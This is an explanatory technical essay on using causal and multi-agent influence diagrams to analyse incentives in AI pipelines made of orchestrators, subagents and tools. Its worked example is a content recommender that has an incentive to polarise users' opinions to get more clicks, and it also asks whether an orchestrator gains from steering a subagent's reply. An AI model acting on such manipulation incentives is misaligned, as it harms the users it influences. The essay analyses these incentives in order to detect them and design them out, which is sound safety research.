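# How incentives change when the components of an AI pipeline are modelled as separate players

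## Influence diagrams and the four incentive measures

An AI pipeline is a system of model calls and tools that feed their outputs to one another. Usually one component, the orchestrator, divides the task, briefs the others and uses what they return. A subagent receives a brief and chooses its output, and it may have its own reward. A tool, such as a calculator or a search index, applies a fixed rule to its input and does not adapt to rewards. Causal influence diagrams are graphs of cause and effect with decisions and goals marked on them. They can be used to work out which signals each component has an incentive to react to, what information would help it, and what it would gain from influencing.

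Suppose an orchestrator briefs a subagent and builds its final answer on the reply. Does the orchestrator have reason to steer that reply, for example by wording the brief to get a convenient one? That may depend on whether the analyst counts one agent or two, even though the running system is the same either way. If the two components form one agent, the reply is an intermediate step in that agent's own work, and talk of steering sounds odd. With two agents, the orchestrator is influencing another party, and steering starts to sound like manipulation.

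Here, "incentive" describes how a component behaves, or how well it could score, when it pursues its objective as well as possible. The term doesn't imply that the component has wishes or awareness. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this approach is practical because it lets an analyst predict behaviour, though imperfectly, without knowing how a system works inside. The analyst only has to assume that the system is capable enough to find what serves its goal.

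### Causal graphs and d-separation

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. The graph is based on a structural causal model, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Each variable $V$ gets its value from a function $f^V$ of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its own noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another and are the only source of randomness, so fixing them all at some setting $\varepsilon$ determines the value of every variable.

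An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. $W_x$ denotes the resulting value of another variable $W$. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. For example, a short reply from a subagent is evidence that the brief was narrow, but if an engineer truncates the reply, its length is not evidence about the brief. A soft intervention $g^X$ replaces the function for $X$ with a different function of the same parents, so $X$ can still depend on them.

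The graph alone also determines which variables can carry information about which others, through a rule called d-separation. The rule applies to paths between two variables, which may follow arrows in either direction, and a set $Z$ of variables whose values are known. A variable in $Z$ blocks a path if it is in the middle of a chain ($A \to B \to C$) or a fork, where one cause has two effects ($A \leftarrow B \to C$). A collider, where two causes share an effect ($A \to B \leftarrow C$), blocks the path unless $Z$ contains $B$ or something downstream of $B$. If $Z$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given $Z$ whatever the model's parameters are. Otherwise they are d-connected, and some choice of parameters makes them dependent given $Z$.

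Suppose two subagents that never communicate receive the same document, and an orchestrator merges their replies into a report. Two paths connect the replies. One is a fork at the document, which is open until the document's content is known. A mistake in the document shows up in both replies, so each reply is evidence about the other. The other path is a collider at the report, which is closed until someone reads the report. The document alone therefore d-separates the replies, but the document and the report together do not, because a reader who finds an error in the report and knows that the first reply was clean can infer that the second was faulty.

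### Decisions, utilities and players

A causal influence diagram divides the nodes of such a graph into chance nodes, decision nodes and utility nodes. Arrows into a decision node, called information links, show what the agent observes before choosing. Utility nodes have no children. A decision node has no function until the agent adopts a policy $\pi$, which maps observations to choices and may randomise. With a policy, the diagram and its parameters form an ordinary structural causal model, in which interventions are well defined. An optimal policy maximises the agent's expected utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utility nodes.

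Decision analysts invented influence diagrams to help people choose well. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how machine learning systems behave after training on an objective. Its theorems cover diagrams with a single decision. A single decision can represent supervised learning or the choice of a whole policy for a sequential task, but a pipeline in which several components choose separately needs more than these theorems.

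The standard tool for modelling several agents is the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced. Each decision node and utility node belongs to a player, and each player chooses its policy to maximise its own expected utility. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) gave the arrows causal meaning, so that interventions also apply to games. They point out that causal questions are harder in games because an analyst must account for dependencies between the players' strategies as well as those in the environment. If one player's observations are changed, another player may change its policy in response.

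*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues) illustrates the MAID with a store and a customer. The store sees its stock level and sets a full or a half price. The customer sees the price, knows how much they want the product, and decides whether to buy. Stock affects only the store's payoff, and the customer's desire for the product affects the store only through the purchase. The diagram shows both facts as missing arrows.

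The usual prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by departing alone. In symbols, for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\hat\pi^i$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\pi^i,\,\pi^{-i})}[\mathcal{U}^i] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat\pi^i,\,\pi^{-i})}[\mathcal{U}^i],$$

where $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other players.

A game can have several equilibria, some of which depend on threats that a player would not carry out. Suppose the store can charge either 10 or 5, and a keen customer values the product at 12. If the customer's policy is to buy only at 5, the store does best to charge 5, and the customer, who is never offered the higher price, cannot gain by changing policy. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though a customer who was charged 10 would do better to buy, gaining 2, than to refuse. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out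 such cases by requiring equilibrium play in every part of the game that can be solved on its own. Everitt and colleagues observe that the customer's choice can be solved on its own in the MAID but not in the conventional game tree.

They add in the discussion under their post that a subgame perfect equilibrium always exists if a player can coordinate its several decisions through a shared random bit. Without one, existence is guaranteed only under conditions on memory, such as players remembering their earlier choices and what they knew at the time. This matters for pipelines because separate model calls with separate contexts often have no such memory.

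### Value of information and the response incentive

Let $\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$ be the best expected utility attainable in a model $\mathcal{M}$ with decision $D$. An observation $X$ is material if deleting the information link $X \to D$ lowers $\mathcal{V}^*$. A variable $X$ that the agent does not currently observe has value of information if it would be material once the link $X \to D$ was added. This applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, because otherwise the added link would create a cycle.

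The value of information is the difference between the best expected payoff a player can get with the information and the best they can get without it. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives a minimal example in which a player earns 1 for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed and 0 otherwise. A player who guesses blind earns 0.5 on average and one who sees the coin earns 1, so the value of information is 0.5.

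The graphical test needs no numbers. Call an observation $X$ nonrequisite if the decision and the remaining observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of $D$:

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid \big(\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}\big) \setminus \{X\}.$$

Here $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ is the set of observations and $\mathbf{U}^D$ is the set of utility nodes that the decision can affect. An observation that fails this condition is requisite. Everitt and colleagues prove that $X$ can have positive value of information in a diagram exactly when $X$ is requisite after the link $X \to D$ is added. In the graph $X \to D \to U$, for instance, $X$ has no value of information because it affects utility only through a decision the agent controls.

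A nonrequisite observation has no value. This follows directly from d-separation, and earlier work had shown it. The converse, that a requisite observation can have value, is harder to prove because a d-connected variable may be statistically related to utility without helping the decision. For example, it may raise the payoff of every option by the same amount, which never changes which option is best. The proof therefore has to construct, for each graph in which the observation is requisite, numerical values under which observing it improves the attainable score.

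A response incentive concerns variables that affect the decision, whether or not the agent observes them directly. A policy responds to $X$ if some intervention $do(X=x)$ changes the decision under some setting of the noise, so that $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$. $X$ has a response incentive if *all* optimal policies respond to it. If even one optimal policy does not, the agent can achieve its objective equally well without responding to $X$.

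A diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ exactly when its minimal reduction, formed by deleting the information link from every nonrequisite observation, contains a directed path from $X$ to $D$. This is because an optimal policy can ignore nonrequisite observations, so any influence it cannot ignore must arrive through a requisite one.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the reduction with a university's grade predictor, which observes an applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which high school the applicant attended, high school affects education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects only the predictor's input, so it is nonrequisite. The reduction removes its link, and no response incentive on gender is possible. The link from high school remains, which leaves a path from race through high school to the prediction. Race therefore admits a response incentive even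 though the predictor does not observe it.

Race has no value of information in that diagram, because high school already provides all the information about the grade that race would. If the predictor can't observe high school, there is no longer a path from race to the decision, but knowing race could now improve the prediction. A designer who checked only one of the two measures would misjudge one of the two designs.

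### Value of control and the instrumental control incentive

A variable has value of control if the agent could do better by also choosing the rule that sets it:

$$\max_{g^X} \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{g^X}) \;>\; \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}_{g^X}$ is the same model with $X$ following the new rule $g^X$.

The value of control in the coin game is also 0.5, because a player who cannot see the coin but can fix it at heads guesses heads every time. The graph admits value of control for $X$ exactly when the minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. The path can bypass the decision or pass through it. If it passes through the decision, control helps by improving what the agent knows, as when someone replaces a noisy sensor with one that copies its input faithfully. The grade predictor's graph does not admit value of control for gender, because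 gender's only path to accuracy runs through the prediction and includes a link that the reduction deletes.

The measure does not depend on what the agent is able to do. Carey and colleagues note that a chess program would always benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, though no move brings this about. This is a serious gap for the orchestrator, which would nearly always gain from dictating the subagent's reply. That gain is little evidence of whether the orchestrator will use the brief to influence the reply.

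The instrumental control incentive requires that the agent be able to influence $X$, as well as that controlling $X$ be useful. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual, written $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$. In a run of the model where the agent follows an optimal policy, $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have taken if the decision had been $d$. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility that results in the same run if the decision stays as the policy made it, $X$ is set to $X_d$, and everything downstream of $X$ adjusts. The alternative decision $d$ therefore affects this utility only through $X$.

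The post *Incentives from a causal perspective* offers a picture of the same construction. Give the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through the variable and one that acts in every other way. If the copy that works through the variable makes a difference to utility, the incentive is present. In the formal definition, a variable $X$ has an instrumental control incentive in a decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$ (a particular set of observed values) if, whichever optimal policy $\pi^*$ the agent follows, the expectation of $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ in that context differs from the expectation of $\mathcal{U}$:

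$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} - \mathcal{U} \;\big|\; \mathbf{pa}^D\,\big] \;\neq\; 0.$$

Statisticians who study mediation call the difference between the two expectations a natural indirect effect. If every optimal policy changes $X$ as a side effect, but $X$ does not affect utility, the two expectations are equal and there is no incentive.

The graphical test is the simplest of the four. The diagram admits the incentive exactly when some directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node, $D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$. The path is necessary because if the decision does not affect $X$, then $X_d$ is just $X$, and if $X$ does not affect utility, forcing it to another value does not change utility. To show that the path is sufficient, let each variable on it copy the one before, so that utility is 1 when the decision is 1 and 0 when the decision is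 0. The optimal choice is then 1, and sending the alternative choice 0 through $X$ alone lowers utility to 0.

### The four measures on a content recommender

Everitt and colleagues apply the framework to a system that picks posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. The system observes a model of the user's original opinions before it chooses. The original opinions and the posts produce the user's influenced opinions, and the posts and influenced opinions then determine the clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make the user easier to predict.

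The minimal reduction is the same as the original diagram because the system's only observation, the model of opinions, is requisite. The model reflects the original opinions, which affect later clicks. *Agent Incentives* gives the two control measures for this diagram, and the other two columns below follow from applying its tests.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
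|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | admits | admits | admits | none |
| Model of opinions | admits | admits | admits | none |
| Influenced opinions | none | none | admits | admits |
| Clicks | none | none | admits | admits |

Variables upstream of the decision can inform and affect it, but the decision cannot affect them. The decision can affect downstream variables, which come too late to inform it. All four variables have value of control, so that measure alone cannot identify the worrying case. The instrumental control incentive on clicks is harmless, since getting clicks is the system's job. The designers feared the same incentive on influenced opinions, where the system could use posts that stir strong emotion to make later clicks easier to get.

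The entries depend on what else the agent observes. If the recommender could see the original opinions directly, those opinions together with the decision would d-separate the model of opinions from clicks, and the model would lose its value. Similarly, a subagent's summary loses its value once the orchestrator can read its source, provided the summary affects only the orchestrator's choice.

The diagram also suggests a way to remove the incentive to influence the user's opinions. If the system is rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, influenced opinions no longer lie on any path from posts to utility. This works only if the predictions reflect the original user. If the model has learned the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions, the incentive returns.

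### When a graph admits an incentive and a model has it

A graph *admits* an incentive if some set of numbers on it produces that incentive. A model with its numbers filled in either *has* the incentive or doesn't. Everitt and colleagues prove that their tests are sound (if a test fails, no choice of numbers on that graph yields the incentive) and complete (if it succeeds, at least one choice does). A negative result is therefore much stronger than a positive one, as long as the graph is right. If the analyst forgets an arrow, such as one for a log file that the subagent reads, a negative result no longer rules out the incentive.

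A small version of the recommender shows how much the graph leaves undetermined. The numbers are invented, and the results are calculated from the definition rather than taken from a published analysis. The system shows either a political or an apolitical post, and political posts agitate the user. A calm user clicks on an apolitical post with probability 0.30 and a political one with probability 0.20. Agitation adds a fixed amount to either probability. In the column headed "opinion switched", the system shows its best post, but the user has the opinion that the other post would have caused.

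| Added by agitation | Political post | Apolitical post | Best post | Click rate, opinion switched | Incentive on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | political | 0.20 | has |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | apolitical | 0.35 | has |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | apolitical | 0.30 | lacks |

The graph is identical in all three rows. In the top row, the system shows a post that the user likes less, purely for its effect on opinion, which is the manipulation the designers had in mind. In the bottom row, opinion has no effect on clicks, so there is no incentive. In the middle row, the model meets the definition of the incentive, because clicks would change if the post's effect on opinion changed, but the best policy leaves the user calm. So even in a model with known numbers, an instrumental control incentive means only that a channel of influence matters to utility. We also have to examine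 the optimal policy to learn whether the agent uses that channel, and in which direction.

For a similar reason, the diagrams can't show how strong an incentive is. An arrow shows that one variable may affect another but not by how much, so graphs with a decisive effect and graphs with a negligible one look alike. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't help compare the strength of different incentives. They also acknowledge that the analyst has to know the causal structure, which is easier when designers chose it themselves, and that the diagrams are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time. This last limitation matters for an orchestrator that decides mid-task which subagents to call.

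### Revisions to the definitions

The names and definitions have changed between papers. Early papers use the terms "observation incentive" and "intervention incentive" for what later papers call "value of information" and "value of control". The 2020 paper calls the instrumental control incentive a control incentive and defines it slightly more loosely. Its definition requires that, for every optimal policy, some decision context and some alternative decision make the two expectations differ. The context may therefore vary between policies, whereas the 2021 definition fixes the context first.

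Carey's thesis contains an extended version of the 2021 paper, titled "Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact". The 2020 preprint now has the same title. The extended version's definitions cover sets of variables, so an analyst can consider everything a subagent returns together. It defines response incentives using soft interventions. This makes no difference for a single variable, because under any fixed setting of the noise a soft intervention gives the variable a particular value, just as $do(X=x)$ does. The graphical tests for single variables stay the same.

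The main addition is the impact incentive, which covers side effects that the instrumental control incentive leaves out. It is present when every optimal policy moves a variable more than a threshold distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. A diagram admits an impact incentive whenever the decision is upstream of both the variable and a utility node, even if no directed path connects the variable and the utility node. For example, a recommender might change a user's tastes without gaining from the change, because the videos people already like to click on are also persuasive.

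Carey also describes a case he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which bears on whether to count one agent or two. In Q-learning, a system learns a function $q(s,d)$ that estimates the reward to expect from action $d$ in state $s$, then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole learner is modelled as one agent that maximises reward, the next state passes the test for an instrumental control incentive, because the agent's action affects the next state, which affects the reward.

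If only the inner part that picks the action with the highest $q$ is treated as the agent, the incentive disappears. The estimate depends on the current state and action, not on anything later, so the effect on the next state becomes a side effect. Adding the estimator as a second player, penalised for prediction error, does not restore the incentive. The machine is physically the same in each version, and Carey warns that its influence on the next state may still be finely tuned to the reward, regardless of what the diagram of the inner part shows.

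## Drawing the pipeline as one agent and as several players

In the Q-learning case, whether an incentive existed depended on which part of the system counted as the agent. Anyone who draws a pipeline also has to choose what counts as an agent, and needs a reason for that choice. The analyst first lists the calls, tools and messages, then draws arrows to show what each call can read, decides which components are players, and gives each player a utility. The list and arrows describe the software, so they stay the same however many agents the analyst counts.

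### Calls, messages and what each call can read

Every model call and tool gets a node for its output. An arrow goes from each piece of text in a call's context to that call, and a log of one complete run shows most of these arrows.

The brief usually contains more than the prompt. Under the formal definition of such systems in *SwarmBench* (2026), an orchestrator that creates a subagent specifies the subagent's role, underlying model, tools and local context. These choices can all affect the reply, so they all belong in the brief's node.

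The arrows missing from a diagram matter as much as the ones that are there. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-research pipeline called LEAD-RL, in which each subagent searches in its own isolated context and sends a report to the main agent. The search results reach the main agent only through that report, so the diagram has no direct arrow between them. The pipeline also makes two easily overlooked kinds of call. One checks each report before it goes back and can require more research, and the other checks the final answer. Since a causal graph can't contain loops, each new attempt after a failed check needs its own node.

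Shared memory also creates arrows that are easy to miss. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems in which the workers write lessons into a common memory that shapes their later outputs. One worker can therefore influence another without sending it a message.

Some orchestrators decide during the task how many subagents to create, and a fixed diagram cannot show that directly. The analyst can draw every subagent that might be called and let the unused ones return a blank, or draw a separate diagram for each configuration. The first option keeps the choice of which subagents to call inside the model, but it makes the graph larger.

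### Which components are players

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for agency that works on this kind of graph. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different consequences. One example is a mouse on ice that chooses left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it 70% of the time. If the cheese were usually on the left, and the mouse had a chance to learn this, it would go left instead. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is not an agent by this test, because it wouldn't change shape for a wider pipe.

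The change has to last long enough for the system to learn about it. We can test whether a subagent is a player by changing how the orchestrator uses its reports throughout training, but not by truncating a report in a single run after training has ended. Kenton and colleagues add a control, which repeats the experiment with the component's output cut off from everything downstream. If the policy still shifts, the component was not adapting for the sake of its output's effects.

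A calculator fails the test because it would still return 4 for 2 + 2 if the orchestrator began to read every answer with its sign reversed. Its programmers, however, might rewrite it. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat whose heater suddenly starts cooling the room. The thermostat adapts only if the people who design it are counted as part of the system. Whether a component passes the test therefore depends on whether the analyst includes the process that made it.

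The same goes for a frozen subagent, one whose weights no longer change. The training process that produced it passes the test, but the finished policy generally fails. A frozen language model may still adapt to what it reads, however, and Chen and colleagues treat edits to written memory as the main way this happens. If a subagent starts every task with a blank context and never learns how anyone uses its reports, we can draw it as a chance node with a fixed rule. If its prompt or memory describes the consequences, we have to run the test. Either way, its behaviour may still reflect whatever its training rewarded.

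A subagent that trains alongside the orchestrator easily qualifies as a separate player. If the orchestrator learns to discard long reports, and this lowers the subagent's reward, training will push the subagent towards shorter reports. The multi-player model then describes the policies that training tends to produce, even if the developers freeze both components before release.

A single model can also be called in several roles. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) gives the example of MATPO, a method that trains one language model to alternate between dividing a problem and solving the parts. The two roles remain separate decisions even though they share weights. If the instructions always show which role the model is in, one rule that depends on the role can in principle do anything that two separate rules could. In practice, training the model in one role may also change how it behaves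 in the other.

The situation is different when the model can't tell its calls apart. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes forgetful agents, which lose track of what they saw or chose earlier, from absent-minded ones, which don't know whether they have already made a decision. A forgetful agent can have a different rule for each decision, but an absent-minded agent has to use the same rule for decisions it can't tell apart.

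Their illustration is a driver who passes two identical exits. Taking the first is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. A driver who could tell the exits apart would take the second and get 4. A driver who can't must continue with the same probability $p$ at each exit, which gives an expected value of $4p(1-p)+p^2$. The maximum is 4/3, at $p = 2/3$. A model that receives an identical prompt at two stages of a pipeline has the same problem as the driver who can't tell the exits apart, and a stage label in the prompt would remove it.

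This test is stricter than common usage. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, model each agent as a player with its own strategies and payoffs. This is a convenient way to sort a large literature, but it would count a frozen subagent as a player even though the subagent never reacts to what the orchestrator does with its work.

### What each player is trying to achieve

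Kenton and colleagues also offer a way to find what a player's utility includes. Their test removes all of a variable's downstream effects and checks whether the player still adapts to changes in how the variable arises. If the player does, the variable matters to it for its own sake. Suppose a subagent receives a quality score that the orchestrator also uses when writing the answer. If the subagent still adapts to changes in the scoring after the orchestrator stops using the score, the score is part of the subagent's utility.

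Their procedure then assigns decisions to the same agent if they adapt to the same utility node, and to separate players otherwise. The procedure's guarantee assumes that every agent responds optimally, so a component with mistaken beliefs about the game could lead to a wrong grouping. For a trained pipeline, the natural place to look for utilities is the reward the developers used, which differs a great deal across recent systems.

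*E$^3$-Orch* (2026) trains only the orchestrator, rewarding it for task performance, low cost and well-formed plans. The components that carry out the plans stay frozen and count as part of the environment, so the orchestrator is the only player and the subagents are chance nodes. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes the opposite arrangement, in which a search subagent called s3 is trained while the model that uses its findings stays frozen. s3 is rewarded for how much more accurate it makes that model than a simple search would. The subagent is then the only player, and the frozen model helps determine how much utility the subagent gets from its output.

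Separate rewards call for separate players. The method in *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), called M-GRPO, uses different language models for the main agent and the subagents, and each maximises its own objective. The main agent's server writes its rewards to a shared database, and the subagents' server reads the ones it needs before computing the subagents' rewards. The two utilities are therefore linked without having to be equal. Hao and colleagues write such a mixture as

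$$u_i = \alpha_i v_i^{\text{self}} + (1-\alpha_i)\,v^{\text{col}},$$

where $v_i^{\text{self}}$ is the player's private payoff, $v^{\text{col}}$ is the team's, and $\alpha_i$ runs from 0 for a pure team player to 1 for a purely self-interested one.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 is harder to classify because accounts of its training disagree. Wu and colleagues say that only the main agent is updated while the subagents stay frozen, which would make it a one-player system. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a stage with frozen subagents followed by a stage of joint training. If so, the one-player drawing fits only the first stage. The survey notes that Moonshot has not published the full algorithm.

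LEAD-RL uses a single set of weights for every role, and its only team reward is whether the final answer is correct. This resembles one agent with one objective, but the training signal for subagents also depends on a separate judge. Training compares several attempts at the same question and gives each a positive or negative "advantage" based on its score relative to the others. The judge labels each subagent's report helpful, neutral or harmful, and the label limits how much of the team's advantage the subagent receives. With team advantages of 1 and −1, and before a weighting that depends on the stage of training and the number of subagents, the rule gives the following results.

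| Report judged | Attempt did better than average | Attempt did worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

A helpful report scores one point more than a harmful one, regardless of the team's result. The subagent's training therefore rewards the judged quality of its report as well as the team's success. The judge sees the question, the correct answer, the brief, the report and the evidence the subagent found, but not the main agent's final answer. An accurate diagram would give the subagent its own utility node, with arrows from the judge's label and the team's result. It would still be an approximation, because each update changes the weights that both roles share.

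The extra signal seems to affect behaviour. Wu and colleagues report accuracy 2.49 points higher on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, than with joint training in which subagents received the team's credit. The longest chain of sequential steps was also 24.5% shorter, although the reward did not include speed. They hypothesise that better reports save the main agent from repeating searches. Still, the comparison suggests that an analyst should take utilities from the signal that drives the updates rather than from the stated objective.

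Many pipelines have no joint training at all, only prompts. Chen and colleagues model these as a game in which the orchestrator cares about the whole output $x$ and each worker $i$ cares about its own subtask:

$$U(x) = \sum_i u_i(x_i \mid \tau_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} \psi_{ij}(x_i, x_j \mid \tau_i, \tau_j).$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the subtask that the orchestrator assigns to worker $i$, and $\psi_{ij}$ captures how two workers' outputs fit together, such as two pieces of code that share an interface. Worker $i$'s payoff includes only $u_i$, so no worker has an incentive to improve the fit. This is a reasonable way to model a worker whose prompt is "write this function". If the prompt also included an instruction to keep the function compatible with another worker's, the worker's utility should include $\psi_{ij}$. But a prompt is weaker evidence of a worker's utility than a reward is, because the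 model may not pursue the goal stated in the prompt.

### Three drawings of an example pipeline

Suppose an orchestrator sees whether a claim is true, $X$, and writes a brief, $M$. A subagent sees only $M$ and returns a report, $Y$. Utility, $U$, depends on $X$ and $Y$. The causal arrows are $X \to M \to Y \to U$ and $X \to U$. There is no direct arrow from $X$ to $Y$ because the subagent can't check the claim, and none from $M$ to $U$ because the brief affects utility only through the report. The analyst can draw this pipeline in three ways.

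| | Pooled merge | Factored merge | Split model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | one | one | orchestrator and subagent |
| Decisions | one, which sets $M$ and $Y$ together | $M$ and $Y$ | $M$ and $Y$ |
| Observations | $X$ | $X$ for $M$; $M$ for $Y$ | $X$ for $M$; $M$ for $Y$ |
| Utility | $U(X,Y)$ | $U(X,Y)$ | $U^O(X,Y)$ for the orchestrator, $U^S(X,Y)$ for the subagent |

The pooled merge is the simplest, and all the single-decision theorems apply to it. But it gives the subagent's part of the work access to $X$, which the real subagent lacks. This doesn't change the best attainable utility if the brief can take at least two values, because the orchestrator can then use the brief to tell the subagent whether the claim is true. If the orchestrator must use a fixed template that can't convey this, the pooled merge overstates what the pipeline can do.

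The factored merge keeps the real limits on the information available to each call. In Fox and colleagues' terms, it is a forgetful agent, because it writes the report without access to the input it used to write the brief. It best fits a pipeline trained on one shared reward. The split model has the same arrows between $X$, $M$ and $Y$ but gives each decision its own player and utility, so it fits a pipeline with separate rewards.

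An analyst may also use the split model when the two rewards are equal. The best joint policy of the factored merge is then an equilibrium of the split model, because neither player can improve on it alone. But not every equilibrium of the split model is a best joint policy, as the last part of this section shows.

### How each call's best rule depends on the other's

A decision rule is the part of a policy that covers one decision. One rule is strategically relevant to another if changing the first can change which version of the second is best. Hammond and colleagues give a graphical test for this, taken from Koller and Milch. To check whether the rule for a decision $D'$ is relevant to the rule for a decision $D$, we add a new parent $\Pi_{D'}$ to $D'$ to represent the rule for $D'$. That rule is relevant if $\Pi_{D'}$ is d-connected to the utility downstream of $D$, given $D$ and everything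 observed at $D$.

In the factored merge, the orchestrator's best rule depends on the subagent's rule, because the best brief depends on what the subagent will do with it. In the graph, the new parent $\Pi_Y$ has an open path $\Pi_Y \to Y \to U$, since the orchestrator has access to $X$ and $M$ but not $Y$.

The orchestrator's rule matters to the subagent's as well, by a less obvious path: $\Pi_M \to M \leftarrow X \to U$. The brief $M$ is a collider on this path, and the subagent knows its value, so it does not block the path. Nor does $X$, which the subagent doesn't know. A subagent that reads "check this one carefully" can't tell what those words imply about the claim unless it knows when the orchestrator writes them. Both results together are

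$$\Pi_Y \not\perp U \mid \{M, X\}, \qquad \Pi_M \not\perp U \mid \{Y, M\}.$$

An agent has sufficient recall if there are no cycles of relevance among its own decision rules. In the factored merge, each rule is relevant to the other, so the agent lacks sufficient recall.

For a single agent, the same condition is called solubility. In a soluble diagram, the decisions can be ordered so that the best rule for each does not depend on the rules for earlier ones. The analyst can therefore find the best overall policy by solving the last decision, fixing its rule, and working backwards. The factored merge is not soluble because neither of the two possible orders works.

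In the split model, relevance still runs both ways as long as each player's utility depends on $X$ and $Y$. But sufficient recall restricts only relevance among a single player's decisions, so it holds here because each player has just one. Hammond and colleagues cite Koller and Milch's theorem that any game with sufficient recall has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies, which randomise separately at each decision. The players may have to randomise to reach equilibrium, because the guarantee of an equilibrium without randomisation, which Fox and colleagues discuss, requires that relevance never form a cycle, even between players.

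The merged agent still has a best policy despite the failure in the factored merge, because each call has finitely many deterministic rules and randomising can't beat the best combination of them. Forgetting becomes a problem when the agent plays against somebody else. Fox and colleagues describe Bob, who plays matching pennies against Alice. He has to submit heads or tails in advance, then confirm it on the day without remembering what he submitted, and he loses if his two answers disagree.

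Suppose Bob wins when his confirmed side matches Alice's. To stop Alice from exploiting him, he must make "heads twice" and "tails twice" equally likely, but if he randomises separately each time, he then wins at most a quarter of the games. He could win at least half by always choosing the side Alice plays more often, but Alice would then switch, so no pair of behavioural policies is stable. A single coin flip that Bob can use for both decisions restores an equilibrium. The same problem could arise when two merged calls face an adversarial checker, and a shared random seed would fix it.

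### Value of information with several decisions

The definition of value of information stays the same when there are several decisions, but an agent that loses an observation may revise all its decision rules, not only the one that used it. This makes the graphical test much harder to prove, because another decision can make up for the missing information.

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, settle the question for soluble diagrams. The test deletes information links that carry nothing useful, using the same nonrequisite condition as before. Deleting one link can make another useless, so the process repeats until no such link remains, and the order of deletion makes no difference to the result. An observed chance variable can have positive value exactly when its link survives. That it has no value if the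 link disappears was already known. The new result is that for every surviving link from a chance variable, some choice of numbers makes the observation valuable.

The proof requires more than the single-decision proof, where rewarding a decision for matching a hidden bit was enough. If a later decision also has access to that bit, it can supply the match, and the earlier decision doesn't need the bit. Van Merwijk and colleagues therefore add a reward that forces the later decision to pass on what the earlier one chose.

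Their test leaves out the value of remembering an earlier decision. The agent can always fix its choice of $D$ in advance, so it doesn't need to look up $D$ when making a later decision $D'$, even though the graph can suggest that it does when $D$ affects utility both directly and through $D'$. This omission is serious for a pipeline, because a brief is an earlier decision that a later call observes.

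If the subagent sees $X$, the claim's truth, as well as the brief, the orchestrator's rule no longer matters to the subagent's choice, because knowing $X$ blocks the path through $X$. The diagram therefore becomes soluble. The brief also loses all its value, because $X$ and $Y$ d-separate it from utility. It follows from the definitions that the brief is worth reading in this pipeline only because the subagent lacks the orchestrator's information, which is also what makes the diagram insoluble.

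The theory is incomplete for insoluble diagrams. The simplest tests for showing that an observation is worthless still apply, so an observation is worthless if it is nonrequisite or if the decision it informs can't affect utility. A stronger criterion by Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim can prove more observations worthless, but nobody knows whether it identifies all of them.

Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, prove part of the missing result: under three conditions on the graph, every observation can be valuable for some choice of numbers. The first is that every decision can affect the outcome, and the second is that every observation is requisite. The third is more technical. Roughly, for each decision and each of its observations, the decision's rule must stay d-connected to the outcome given all the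 decisions and observations except that observation, along with any decisions that these fully determine.

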